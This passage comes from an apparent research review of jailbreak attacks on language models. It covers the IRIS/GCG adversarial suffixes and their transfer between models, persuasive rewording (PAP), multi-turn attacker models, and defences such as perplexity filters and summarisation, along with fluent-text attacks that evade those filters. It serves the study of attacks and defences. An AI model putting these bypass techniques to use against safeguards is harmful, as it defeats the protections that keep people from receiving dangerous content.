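| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

The best-known IRIS results come from the AutoDAN version, which had success rates of 54% on OpenAI's o1-mini, 48% on o1-preview, 66% on o3-mini and 90% on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Much of this success comes from the handwritten start, since AutoDAN reached 56% on GPT-4o without IRIS. IRIS added 20 points to that rate and 20 points to GCG's. All of these models are now several generations old.

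Huang and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, which *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes as training that reroutes the internal representations that precede harmful output. One suffix found on ordinary Llama 3 succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests. In the evaluation by the defence's developers, white-box GCG had succeeded on 2.5%, even though it could attack the protected model directly. IRIS reached 65% when a request counted as a success if any of 50 suffixes worked on it.

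This tenfold difference overstates the effect of the refusal penalty, because the 25% result also relied on AutoDAN's handwritten start. On a different set of requests, AutoDAN succeeded against the protected model 34% of the time without IRIS and 46% with it. The protected model is also a retrained copy of the one used in the search, so the suffix did not have to work on a very different model. Removing the original model's refusal direction from the copy led it to give harmful answers to 94% of 50 requests, so the retraining had apparently left that direction largely intact.

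Shared refusal directions might also explain transfer between less closely related models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mapped the refusal direction from one model into another and removed it there. In one case, mapping from a Mamba model, which does not use attention, to a Mistral model gave an attack success rate of 60%, compared with 27% for a random direction. The result shows that two different kinds of model can represent refusal in similar ways, but the experiment edited the target's internal state and did not test whether a string could have the same effect.

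### The dispute over transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested GCG strings on 13 open models and found that transfer between models was unreliable, although Zou and colleagues' 2023 results on commercial models had given the impression that the strings transfer widely. Despite the paper's title, they did not dispute that one string can work on many requests. On four models that were easy to attack, their strings worked even better on new requests from the same collection than on the requests used in the search, and also worked on other subjects, such as hate speech.

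The transfer test used three strings made with each of three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. It measured how much each string raised the share of harmful answers compared with plain requests. The average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and one of the Starling models. Strings did not transfer between Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B in either direction.

The models that resisted had gone through preference training, in which developers adjust a model to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. Models trained only to imitate example answers were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues took Llama 2-7B from before any safety training and trained it to imitate the finished model's answers. The imitation refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the original, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of them on average. But GCG broke it within the first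 few iterations, while the original was much harder to attack. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because Llama 2's developers had also trained it on attacks written by human testers.

Huang and colleagues' results show the same pattern, although they seem to contradict it. The table gives the success rate of the best of 50 GCG suffixes for each pair of models.

| Suffix found on | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.2 | Vicuna |
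|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 88% | 0% | 34% | 56% | 80% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 18% | 26% | 84% | 94% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 4% | 0% | 82% | 94% | 100% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 2% | 2% | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Vicuna | 2% | 2% | 42% | 82% | 80% |

Suffixes from every source worked well on Vicuna, but no suffix made on another model worked on more than 4% of requests to Llama 2 or Llama 3. The choice of target model therefore explains most of the disagreement about plain GCG.

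Preference training does not completely prevent transfer. GPT-3.5 had such training, and Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to it, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the best suffix from Mistral v0.1 reached 92% on GPT-3.5 and the best from Vicuna only 54%. This is evidence against the idea that Vicuna's strings work on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna learned from conversations with OpenAI's models. A better loss also helps, since IRIS with GCG transferred from Llama 3 to GPT-4o on 22% of requests, although it reached only 8% on Llama 2.

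The choice of judge matters less. Huang and colleagues had two judges score the same attacks on five commercial models. The success rates differed by 5 to 15 points, and neither judge was consistently stricter. Such differences can change a ranking, but they can't reduce an 80% success rate to zero. Keyword matching, which Zou and colleagues used, inflates success rates by more.

Choosing the best-scoring suffix has a larger effect. If 50 suffixes all had a true success rate of 50%, the highest scorer would reach about 66% by chance on a test of 50 requests. Meade and colleagues repeated part of Zou and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2-7B, using three suffixes and the original keyword judge. On new requests, the best suffix succeeded 59.7% of the time and the three averaged 38.0%, compared with the 84% that Zou and colleagues had reported.

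The table above has the same problem, because Huang and colleagues chose the best suffix using the same target and requests on which they reported its success. To choose a suffix this way, an attacker would have to send the target 2,500 harmful messages. On GPT-3.5, the best GCG suffix from Llama 3 scored 50% on the requests used to choose it but 20% on new ones. On GPT-4o mini, the rate fell from 10% to 2%. Some of the difference may come from the requests themselves, but the success rate of the best of many strings is a poor estimate of how that string will do on new requests.

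Some requests are also easier to jailbreak than others. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with a suffix's success on new requests and models. One of them depends on the request without the suffix, so a string may look powerful partly because it was tested on easy requests.

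### Where the string stands

Most of these experiments placed the string after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG once to find prefixes and once to find suffixes for 100 requests, then tried each string in both places. They counted an attack as successful if either placement worked.

| Model | Prefixes, original place | Prefixes, either place | Suffixes, original place | Suffixes, either place |
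|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither position was best for every model. A second placement is also a second attempt, so some increase is to be expected.

Placement had a much larger effect on transfer to Vicuna. Suffixes made on Llama 2 succeeded on 24% of requests when placed after the request, and on 73% when success in either position, before or after, was counted. Prefixes from the four other models all succeeded on Vicuna at similar rates, between 48% and 54%, in their original position. Almost any odd text before a request may therefore weaken Vicuna's refusals, and a test with random prefixes could check this. Moving the strings did not make them effective on Llama 2 or Qwen2.5, where strings from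 other models succeeded on at most 1% and 5% of requests in either position.

Eddoubi and colleagues found that later layers attended strongly to successful suffixes, as Ben-Tov and colleagues would predict. With successful prefixes, however, most layers attended more to the harmful request than to the prefix. Attention hijacking may therefore explain how suffixes work, but not adversarial strings in general.

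Jeong and colleagues spread the string over the positions that receive the most attention. They found that these positions change little during the search and depend largely on the request, not on the tokens that GCG eventually chooses. The benefit of spreading the string again varied by model, with GCG's success rising from 52% to 80% on Llama 2-7B but not changing on Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5.

### Which explanations apply to filters

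The experiments on hijacking and the refusal direction all used main models. Hijacking could plausibly work on a guard model too, because the guard's verdict also depends on the internal state at the last token before its output. A string that dominated that state could keep the harmful text from affecting the verdict. The refusal direction is less likely to carry over directly, because a guard model classifies requests instead of refusing them. A guard model may have a similar direction for "harmful", but the IRIS experiments did not look for one.

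In tests on filters, the strings of Hayase and colleagues and of Davies and colleagues worked on new texts, while the published methods tested in *Claudini* tended to overfit. Transfer between filters, which Yang and colleagues and the transfer version of STACK relied on, is as uneven as transfer between main models. These studies did not compare filters by how developers trained them, so Meade and colleagues' explanation remains untested for filters.

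Strings made only for a main model sometimes also get past a filter. OpenAI's o1-mini had what appeared to be an input filter, which returned an error instead of an answer. The best IRIS string got past it on 48 of 50 requests, but the main model then refused more than 20 of those. In a larger set of 2,500 attempts, the filter stopped 1,023, the main model refused 939 and 538 succeeded. Without figures for the same requests without the strings, it is unclear how much the strings helped get past the filter.

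The evidence on position is also indirect. When Jeong and colleagues added Llama Guard 3 as a defence, spreading the tokens left GCG's success rate at 16% and raised the rates of three GCG variants by 2 to 8 percentage points. However, they chose the positions using the main model's attention, and a search using the guard model's attention might choose different ones.

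## How persuasive rewording works as a jailbreak

In persuasive rewording, the attacker rewrites the harmful request as an ordinary message that gives the model a reason to help, whereas token optimisation leaves the request unchanged and adds a string beside it. Rewording needs no gradients or scores and leaves no odd tokens in the text. The best-known method is PAP, which Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*.

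### How PAP writes its messages

Zeng and colleagues began with a list of 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, which they grouped into 15 strategies. Most are ordinary ways to persuade someone, such as citing evidence, giving a compliment or telling a story. They call nine of the techniques unethical, including threats and false promises.

Each entry has a name, a definition and an example about persuading someone to quit smoking. The plain request is "Please quit smoking." The "logical appeal" version supports the same request with reasons: smoking makes several named diseases more likely, each cigarette shortens life by 11 minutes, and quitting reverses some of the damage. It also includes an appeal to make the logical choice.

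An attacker could simply ask a chat model to apply a technique to a harmful request, but the model's own safety training gets in the way. When Zeng and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, it turned one question about self-harm into a request for healthier ways to cope. They therefore trained a model for the job:

1. Collect 120 to 230 examples, each with a harmful request, the name of a technique and a rewording that uses it.
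2. Fine-tune GPT-3.5 on these examples so that it can reword new requests with any of the 40 techniques.
3. Generate a set of rewordings for each request and send them to the target model one at a time.
4. Have GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and count only a 5 as a jailbreak.

All 120 examples in the first study were rewordings of a single harmful question, three for each technique. The fine-tuned model could still apply the techniques to other subjects. Human annotators checked 240 of its rewordings and found that 223 used the intended technique correctly. Zeng and colleagues also set out to check whether the rewordings still asked for the same thing, but reported no separate figure for that.

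### The scan of GPT-3.5

The first study used 42 requests, three for each of the 14 risk categories in OpenAI's usage policy. The researchers generated 20 rewordings of each request with each of 40 techniques, which made 33,600 messages.

GPT-3.5 refused all 42 plain requests, but each category had some rewordings that succeeded. Logical appeal and authority endorsement worked best, succeeding on more than 60% of messages in some categories, while threats worked poorly. Fraud and illegal activity were the most vulnerable categories. GPT-3.5 was less likely to answer requests involving hate, harassment or violence, possibly because clearer guidelines exist for such content.

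No technique worked best in every category. Logical appeal worked well on requests for unauthorised legal advice but less well on political campaigning, where negative emotional appeals did better. Each category had only three requests, so some of these differences may come from the particular requests. The policy also covered tailored financial advice, which is far less dangerous than most of what filters are meant to block.

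### Up to 400 messages per request

For the second study, Zeng and colleagues trained a new rewording model on 230 messages that had succeeded in the scan. They tested it on 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues had published with GCG. In each trial, they tried the 40 techniques until one worked, so ten trials allowed up to 400 messages per request. Within ten trials, PAP succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 2-7B and GPT-4, and on 94% of requests to GPT-3.5.

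A weak attack can look strong if it is tried many times. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if all messages and requests are equally likely to succeed, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives about a 98% chance of at least one success in 400 attempts. A chance of about 0.6% per attempt would be enough for 92%.

The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way, because the search stops at the first answer that scores 5. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge wrongly gives a 5 to one failed answer in 200. A request that never succeeds would then have an 87% chance of being counted as a jailbreak within 400 messages.

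Repetition probably does not fully explain the high success rates. PAP reached 88% on GPT-4 within three trials, or at most 120 messages. Even under McKenzie and colleagues' strict rubric, it reached 99% on Qwen3-14B without filters, using 40 rewordings per request.

The next table compares attacks after three trials. PAIR is a method in which a language model revises its message after each refusal.

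| Attack | Llama 2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

In this table, each request was tried with only a handful of different GCG messages but up to 120 from PAP, so the results don't clearly show that persuasion beats token optimisation, although they are often read that way. The GCG attack used three suffixes, optimised on Vicuna and Llama 2, and their combinations. Zeng and colleagues considered the comparison fair because GCG's search also takes many steps, but an attacker who has already found a suffix can reuse it without repeating the search.

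GPT-4 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-3.5 in the early trials. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a more capable model understands an argument better and so responds to it more. The Claude models don't fit a simple version of this idea, because they resisted persuasion almost completely. Claude 2 was not robust in general, though, as handwritten jailbreak templates succeeded in 376 of 3,850 attempts. Zeng and colleagues thought Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training might explain the difference, but did not test this.

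### In what sense persuasion is universal

A GCG suffix leaves the harmful request readable, whereas a persuasive message changes the request's apparent purpose, for example by saying that the answer will help to prevent harm. The model cannot check this claim, which would sometimes make the answer appropriate if it were true. Zeng and colleagues note that police officers may need detailed information about drug smuggling. Persuasion thus exploits a real uncertainty about who is asking, which developers can't remove just by correcting how a model processes odd tokens.

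The two kinds of text also differ greatly in perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, measured an average perplexity of 27 for PAP messages and nearly 15,900 for GCG messages.

PAP generates new text for every request, so it has no reusable string that could count as a universal jailbreak. An attacker can reuse a technique, but the scan found none that worked well across all categories, so no single technique was universal in the strict sense.

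The rewording model comes closer to a universal jailbreak, because it takes any request and returns messages to try. On three of the five target models, at least one of those messages worked for more than nine requests in ten. Someone with a copy could use it without understanding persuasion, much as they could paste in a suffix. A defender can stop a suffix attack everywhere by blocking the known suffix, but if they block one persuasive message, the rewording model can write another.

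### When the answer fits a milder question

A reworded request can succeed because it asks for less than the original. GPT-4's question about coping is an obvious case, but the change can be subtler. In one success that Zeng and colleagues published, the original request was for a guide to setting up a Ponzi scheme. The model's answer explains that promoters promise high returns and pay early investors with later investors' money, as an encyclopedia would. Whether that answers the original request depends on how much practical detail the judge expects.

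The judge should therefore compare the answer with the original request and check it for useful content, because an answer can stay on the subject and contain very little. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the kind of GPT-4 judge used for PAP scored answers 0.21 too high on average, while the StrongREJECT rubric scored them 0.01 too high. Counting only the top score, as Zeng and colleagues did, should remove part of the GPT-4 judge's excess.

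*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) works backwards from the answer to test whether a jailbreak succeeded. A language model is given only the answer and reconstructs the request that the answer would satisfy. It leaves out the setting and the claimed motive, because jailbreaks routinely change these, and ignores anything the answer merely repeats or refuses. The model then writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. In five separate comparisons, it picks the reconstruction, a decoy or neither as the match for the original. The attack counts as successful if the model picks the reconstruction at least three times.

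Three judge models scored persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP) attacks on Qwen2-7B, a small open model. A plain yes-or-no question and the StrongREJECT rubric served as comparisons.

| Scoring method | Qwen 3.5 as judge | Ministral 3 as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 0% | 2% | 64% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 52% | 6% | 14% |
| Reconstruction | 34% | 18% | 34% |

Depending on the judge model, a researcher using the same yes-or-no question could report that PAP never works or that it usually does. Each judge also helped run the attack, so the columns are separate runs. Reconstruction narrows the range, but its figures are probably too low, because on human-labelled answers it missed many real successes and rarely mistook a refusal for one. All three judges were small models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones might agree more closely.

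### Persuasion against current models

Results from 2024 are weak evidence about today's commercial models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three newer Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using one persuasive message per request. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful. Franco also ran a tree search, in which an attacking model tries several revisions of a message, keeps the most promising and revises those again.

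| Target | Persuasion, all requests | Persuasion, requests answered | Tree search, all requests | Tree search, requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 3.07% | 8.52% | 10.13% |
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 0.69% | 5.02% | 9.74% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 9.50% | 8.75% | 12.07% |

The columns for requests answered exclude empty responses, which Fable 5 gave to 44% of messages across the two attacks. With those excluded, tree search works about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and slightly better on Fable 5.1. Persuasion success rates still differ by more than a factor of ten between models. Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and the easiest to persuade, so a new version can lose resistance that an earlier one had gained.

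Part of that decline may be due to the model that wrote the messages. Franco used a newer one for Fable 5.1 and did not repeat the Fable 5 test with it. Franco's version of PAP also includes role-play, which Zeng and colleagues treat as a separate kind of attack. The low rates are not comparable with the 92% from 2024, because Franco sent one message per request instead of up to 400. The success rate of 40 rewordings against these models is unknown. Franco also tested the models without the filters that a deployed product would add.

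Even a careful reader would sometimes have found these answers hard to judge. In a small sample of answers that all five judges had rated harmful, about a fifth began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the requested content. A judge who read only the opening would have scored those answers as failed jailbreaks.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that persuasion itself has an effect, because they used matched controls. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. For each of seven persuasion principles, they wrote one message that used the principle and a similar one that did not. Across 126,000 conversations, the models complied 35.3% of the time with the control messages and 51.3% of the time with the persuasive ones.

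All three models were affected, even though they reasoned before answering and sometimes noted in that reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. But Meincke and colleagues had chosen substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The 16-point rise shows that persuasion can make a model comply with a borderline request, and the effect may be much smaller for requests that a model consistently refuses. *Call Me A Jerk*, the pilot that Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues published in 2025, found a rise of nearly 40 points, but in an older model that did not reason before answering.

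### Which strategies sway which models

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues tested the same seven principles, from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, on six open models. A model without safety training rewrote each of 520 requests once per principle, and the researchers ranked the principles by how informative the resulting answers were. The table shows the range of those ranks alongside the results of Meincke and colleagues.

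| Principle | Compliance, control | Compliance, persuasion | Rank across six open models (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 5 to 6 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 1 to 4 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 2 to 4 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 1 to 7 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 1 to 6 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 3 to 6 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 5 to 7 |

Reciprocity (returning a favour) did poorly in both studies, while unity (a shared identity) and social proof (what others do) did fairly well. Authority was the most effective technique on two open models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and the least effective on Llama 3.

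Commitment had the largest effect in one study and was near the bottom in the other, probably because the researchers applied it differently. Meincke and colleagues first asked an easier, related question and let the model answer it, whereas Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues had to suggest a commitment within a single message. The earlier exchange also gave the model a relevant answer to build on, so the 36-point rise may not be due to commitment alone. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general ranking.

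Among the open models, persuasion raised the success rate from 1.5% to 27.7% on Llama 2 and from 19.4% to 71.7% on Vicuna. Each request had seven persuasive versions and only one plain one, which accounts for some of the increase. The success rates may also include many answers with little useful information. Llama 3 supposedly complied with 20% of the plain requests, but its answers had an average informativeness of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

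The success rate also depends on the language of the message. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) applied six persuasion techniques to requests about physical harm in four Indian languages. The average success rate was 46.8% on Llama 3.3-70B and 46.1% on GPT-4o mini. The attack succeeded least often in Punjabi on Llama (39.4%) and in Hindi on GPT-4o mini (34.8%).

### Language models that carry on the conversation

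PAP uses single messages that don't adapt to the target's replies. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instructed four reasoning models, which had no special training for the task, to persuade nine target models to answer harmful requests over ten turns. For 68 of the 70 requests, at least one answer received the highest harm score.

The study's headline figure of 97% combines results from 36 pairs of models, with up to 360 answers per request. Results for single targets varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.9%. When the researchers sent the requests directly, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to only 4.3%, which was the highest rate among the nine models in that test.

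Success rates varied almost as much between attackers. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one target, and Qwen3-235B on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or dropped its role and argued against the jailbreak. The attackers used flattery and rapport in 85% of their messages and cited an educational or research purpose in 69%. These percentages measure how often the attackers tried each approach, not how well it worked, and they largely reflect suggestions in the attackers' instructions.

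*PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small attacker model with 3 billion parameters to choose among 40 persuasion techniques over five turns. It used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and gave a higher reward for earlier success. The attacker succeeded on an average of 87.3% of requests to four open models from 2024. TROJail, a trained attacker with no list of persuasion techniques, reached 86.2% in the same tests, so the list added little. Most successes came on the first turn, which suggests the training mainly taught the attacker to write a better opening message.

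Feng and colleagues also tested how well the attacks transfer to other models. An attacker trained against Llama 3.1-8B succeeded on an average of 84% of requests to the other three models, compared with 57% for one trained against the more easily persuaded Mistral-7B. When they replayed successful conversations word for word on the other models, between 41% and 67% still worked, depending on which model the conversations came from.

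## Defences that detect or disrupt unnatural text

Most strings found by token optimisation look like gibberish, and many stop working if a few characters change. Defenders can exploit both weaknesses without judging whether a request is harmful. These defences are simple and work well against plain GCG, but fluent jailbreaks have neither weakness.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For tokens *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, it is

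PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*tᵢ* | *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁)).

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely ones. The table compares an ordinary sentence with a scrambled one. (The probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out the first word because nothing comes before it.)

| Text | Probabilities of the other four words | Product | Perplexity |
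|---|---|---|---|
| Bread rises in the oven | 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.001 | 5.6 |
| Oven the rises bread in | 0.002, 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.01 | 10^−12 | 1,000 |

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure the perplexity of each request and blocks requests that exceed a threshold. Researchers set that threshold in different ways. *ArtPrompt* (2024) used 175.57, the highest perplexity of any plain request in its test collection, while *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) used 1,000. Both calculated perplexity with GPT-2. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) calculated it with the model under attack. They measured 5,000 real, harmless messages to chatbots and set the threshold so that 90% of them passed, which gave values between 245 and 536 for four models.

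*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends perplexity filters because legitimate messages are rarely improbable enough to trigger a false alarm. But Turbal and colleagues chose a threshold that by design blocks one harmless message in ten, which few operators would accept. A much higher threshold would still catch most GCG strings, because their perplexity averages nearly 15,900.

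A perplexity filter can miss a short adversarial string in a long request, because perplexity is calculated from an average over the whole text. Suppose that 80 ordinary tokens have an average −log *p* of 2 and that 20 adversarial tokens have an average of 9. The average over all 100 tokens is 3.4, which gives a perplexity of only 30. If the filter checks 20-token windows instead, the window that contains the string has a perplexity of about 8,100. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested such windows on strings of 20, 10 and 5 tokens. It also suggests that, instead of blocking every message with high perplexity, an operator could pass it to another defence or use it to help identify malicious users.

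The filter still works against plain GCG. In tests by Turbal and colleagues, it cut GCG's success rate from 69% to zero on Qwen2.5-7B and from 77% to zero on Mistral-7B.

### Paraphrasing, retokenisation and voting

Other defences change the request before the main model reads it. In paraphrasing, a second language model rewords the request. A gibberish suffix has no meaning to preserve, so it usually disappears. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* reported in 2023 that paraphrasing cut the attack's success on Vicuna and Guanaco almost to the rate for requests without the suffix, but also made answers worse. The paper therefore recommends paraphrasing only messages that a detector has flagged, so that a harmless message flagged by mistake still gets a reasonable answer.

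Retokenisation splits the same text into different tokens. Many tokenisers build long tokens by repeatedly merging shorter ones. The version in *ArtPrompt* skips 20% of these merges at random, so the main model receives the same characters as a longer sequence of shorter tokens. The model can usually still understand an ordinary sentence, but it no longer receives an adversarial string as the token sequence tested during the attacker's search.

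SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a request, randomly changes some characters in each, has the main model answer every copy and goes with the majority. If each altered copy of a GCG message still works 30% of the time and the defence uses ten copies, the chance that at least six work is about 5%. If a persuasive message still works in 90% of altered copies, the same vote lets it through 99.8% of the time. Voting therefore stops fragile attacks but makes robust ones slightly more reliable. It also requires ten answers for every request.

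*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* notes that, as of late 2023, gradient-based attacks had difficulty with both paraphrasing and perplexity filters, but it also calls for attacks designed against these defences. An attacker with the paraphrasing model's weights could already bypass paraphrasing by finding a prompt that broke the main model, then searching for a text that the paraphrasing model would turn into that prompt. The optimisers of 2023 seemed capable of this, but not of beating a perplexity filter.

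### The PAP study's comparison

Zeng and colleagues tested several of these defences on PAP, using 50 requests and up to ten trials per request. They left out perplexity filters because persuasive messages read like ordinary text. PAP's average perplexity of 27 is far lower than any of the thresholds above.

| Defence | Llama 2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Paraphrasing | 34% | 58% | 60% |
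| Retokenisation | 24% | 62% | 76% |
| Random deletion of tokens | 82% | 84% | 80% |
| Self-evaluation of the answer | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| SmoothLLM, inserting characters | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| SmoothLLM, swapping characters | 92% | 76% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM, overwriting a stretch of text | 92% | 86% | 84% |

As expected from the voting example, SmoothLLM gave Llama 2 no protection and the other two models little. Paraphrasing and retokenisation helped more, but they protected GPT-4 much less than Llama 2. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can still understand an altered message. The study applied these defences only to PAP, so the table does not show whether they work better against GCG.

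Zeng and colleagues then designed three defences. One adds an instruction telling the main model that it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. Another uses GPT-4 to reduce each message to its core question, which the main model answers instead. The third uses GPT-3.5, fine-tuned for the same task on 50 harmless instructions and 50 persuasive messages paired with the plain requests behind them. The next table includes GCG and PAIR. PAP had ten trials and the other attacks had three, so the fall within each row is more informative than the differences between attacks.

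| Attack | Target | No defence | Added instruction | GPT-4 summary | Trained summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | Llama 2-7B | 92% | 30% | 22% | 2% |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 | 94% | 12% | 42% | 4% |
| PAP | GPT-4 | 92% | 38% | 46% | 2% |
| PAIR | Llama 2-7B | 30% | 14% | 4% | 0% |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 42% | 0% | 8% | 6% |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 54% | 14% | 20% | 6% |
| GCG | Llama 2-7B | 16% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
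| GCG | GPT-3.5 | 86% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| GCG | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Summarising a prompt removes any claimed motive, cited evidence and flattery, leaving something close to the plain request, which the main model already refuses. Paraphrasing is a weaker defence because a faithful rewording keeps the persuasive argument along with the request.

A summary also leaves out a GCG suffix, because the suffix is not part of the question. Zeng and colleagues take the success against several attacks as a hint that all jailbreaks may be a form of persuasion. A simpler explanation is that a summariser discards whatever surrounds the question, however it affects the model. The added instruction is better evidence for their idea, because it cut GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 0% while leaving the suffix in place.

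Summarising messages also removes context from harmless requests. On MT-bench, a test of helpfulness scored out of 10, GPT-4's score fell from 8.97 to 6.65 with the trained summariser and to 6.51 with the untrained one. Paraphrasing lowered it to 7.99 and retokenisation to 8.75. The added instruction lowered it only to 8.85, but PAP still succeeded on 38% of requests to GPT-4 with this defence.

The 2% attack success rate with the trained summariser is probably optimistic, because the summariser's training examples came from the same pool as those used to train PAP's rewording model. The summariser did generalise to some other attacks, including the handwritten templates that had sometimes worked on Claude 2, which never succeeded after summarising. But Zeng and colleagues did not test messages designed to stay persuasive when summarised.

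### Optimising for fluent text

Attackers can also make the search itself produce fluent text, by adding perplexity to the loss:

*L*(*x*) = *L*_target(*x*) + *β* *L*_fluency(*x*).

*L*_target is GCG's usual loss, *L*_fluency rises with perplexity, and *β* sets the balance between them. The two terms conflict because the tokens that lower GCG's loss most rarely fit the sentence. Turbal and colleagues note that earlier attempts to enforce fluency often kept the search from reaching its target, especially on models that are more resistant to attacks.

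Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD) takes its candidate tokens from a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. GCG instead takes them from the gradient, which contains no information about whether a token reads well. GCD's search starts with 80 blanks rather than a harmful request followed by a string. In each iteration, the diffusion model proposes likely tokens for some of the positions, and the program fills any remaining blanks in one quick pass. The program then measures the combined loss and keeps the best candidate. GCD needs numerical scores from the main model but no gradients.

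The next table gives success rates for 48 harmful requests on subjects such as hacking and fraud. AutoDAN, which evolves a handwritten jailbreak, also produces fluent text. The perplexity filter did not change the success rates of AutoDAN or GCD.

| Main model | GCG, no filter | GCG, perplexity filter | AutoDAN, with or without filter | GCD, with or without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85% |
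| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 0% | 92% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 3-70B | 4% | 0% | 0% | 71% |

GCD's advantage over GCG is partly due to the test conditions. Turbal and colleagues limited every attack to one hour and used compressed versions of the main models. On the uncompressed Llama 3-8B, GCG reached 25%. GCD also kept searching after its first success, had a judge model rate the full answers and chose from a pool of at least eight candidates. The filter results don't depend on these advantages, since filtering removed all of GCG's successes and none of GCD's.

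The attack needed the fluency term even though a diffusion model proposed the tokens. Without it, the average perplexity on Llama 3-8B rose from 78 to 949, and the success rate behind the filter fell from 85% to 17%. The operator could lower the perplexity threshold, but GCD's prompts for Mistral-7B had an average perplexity of 44, and a threshold low enough to stop them would block more than the one in ten harmless messages that the filter already blocked.

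Making prompts fluent takes extra computation. On a high-end graphics card, an attack took an average of 5 minutes for Mistral-7B and 37 minutes for Llama 3-70B. Filling the blanks before each measurement raised the time per iteration from 1.8 to 4.6 seconds, although the search then needed fewer iterations. The loss of reusability may be a greater drawback for the attacker. GCD generates a new prompt for each request rather than a universal string, and Turbal and colleagues did not test whether its prompts transfer to other models.

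### Detectors that read internal activations

A fluent prompt may still leave traces in the main model's internal state. Some detectors look for these traces using the refusal direction, which IRIS suppresses. A provider can run such a detector on its own model, but not on one it reaches only through another company's service.

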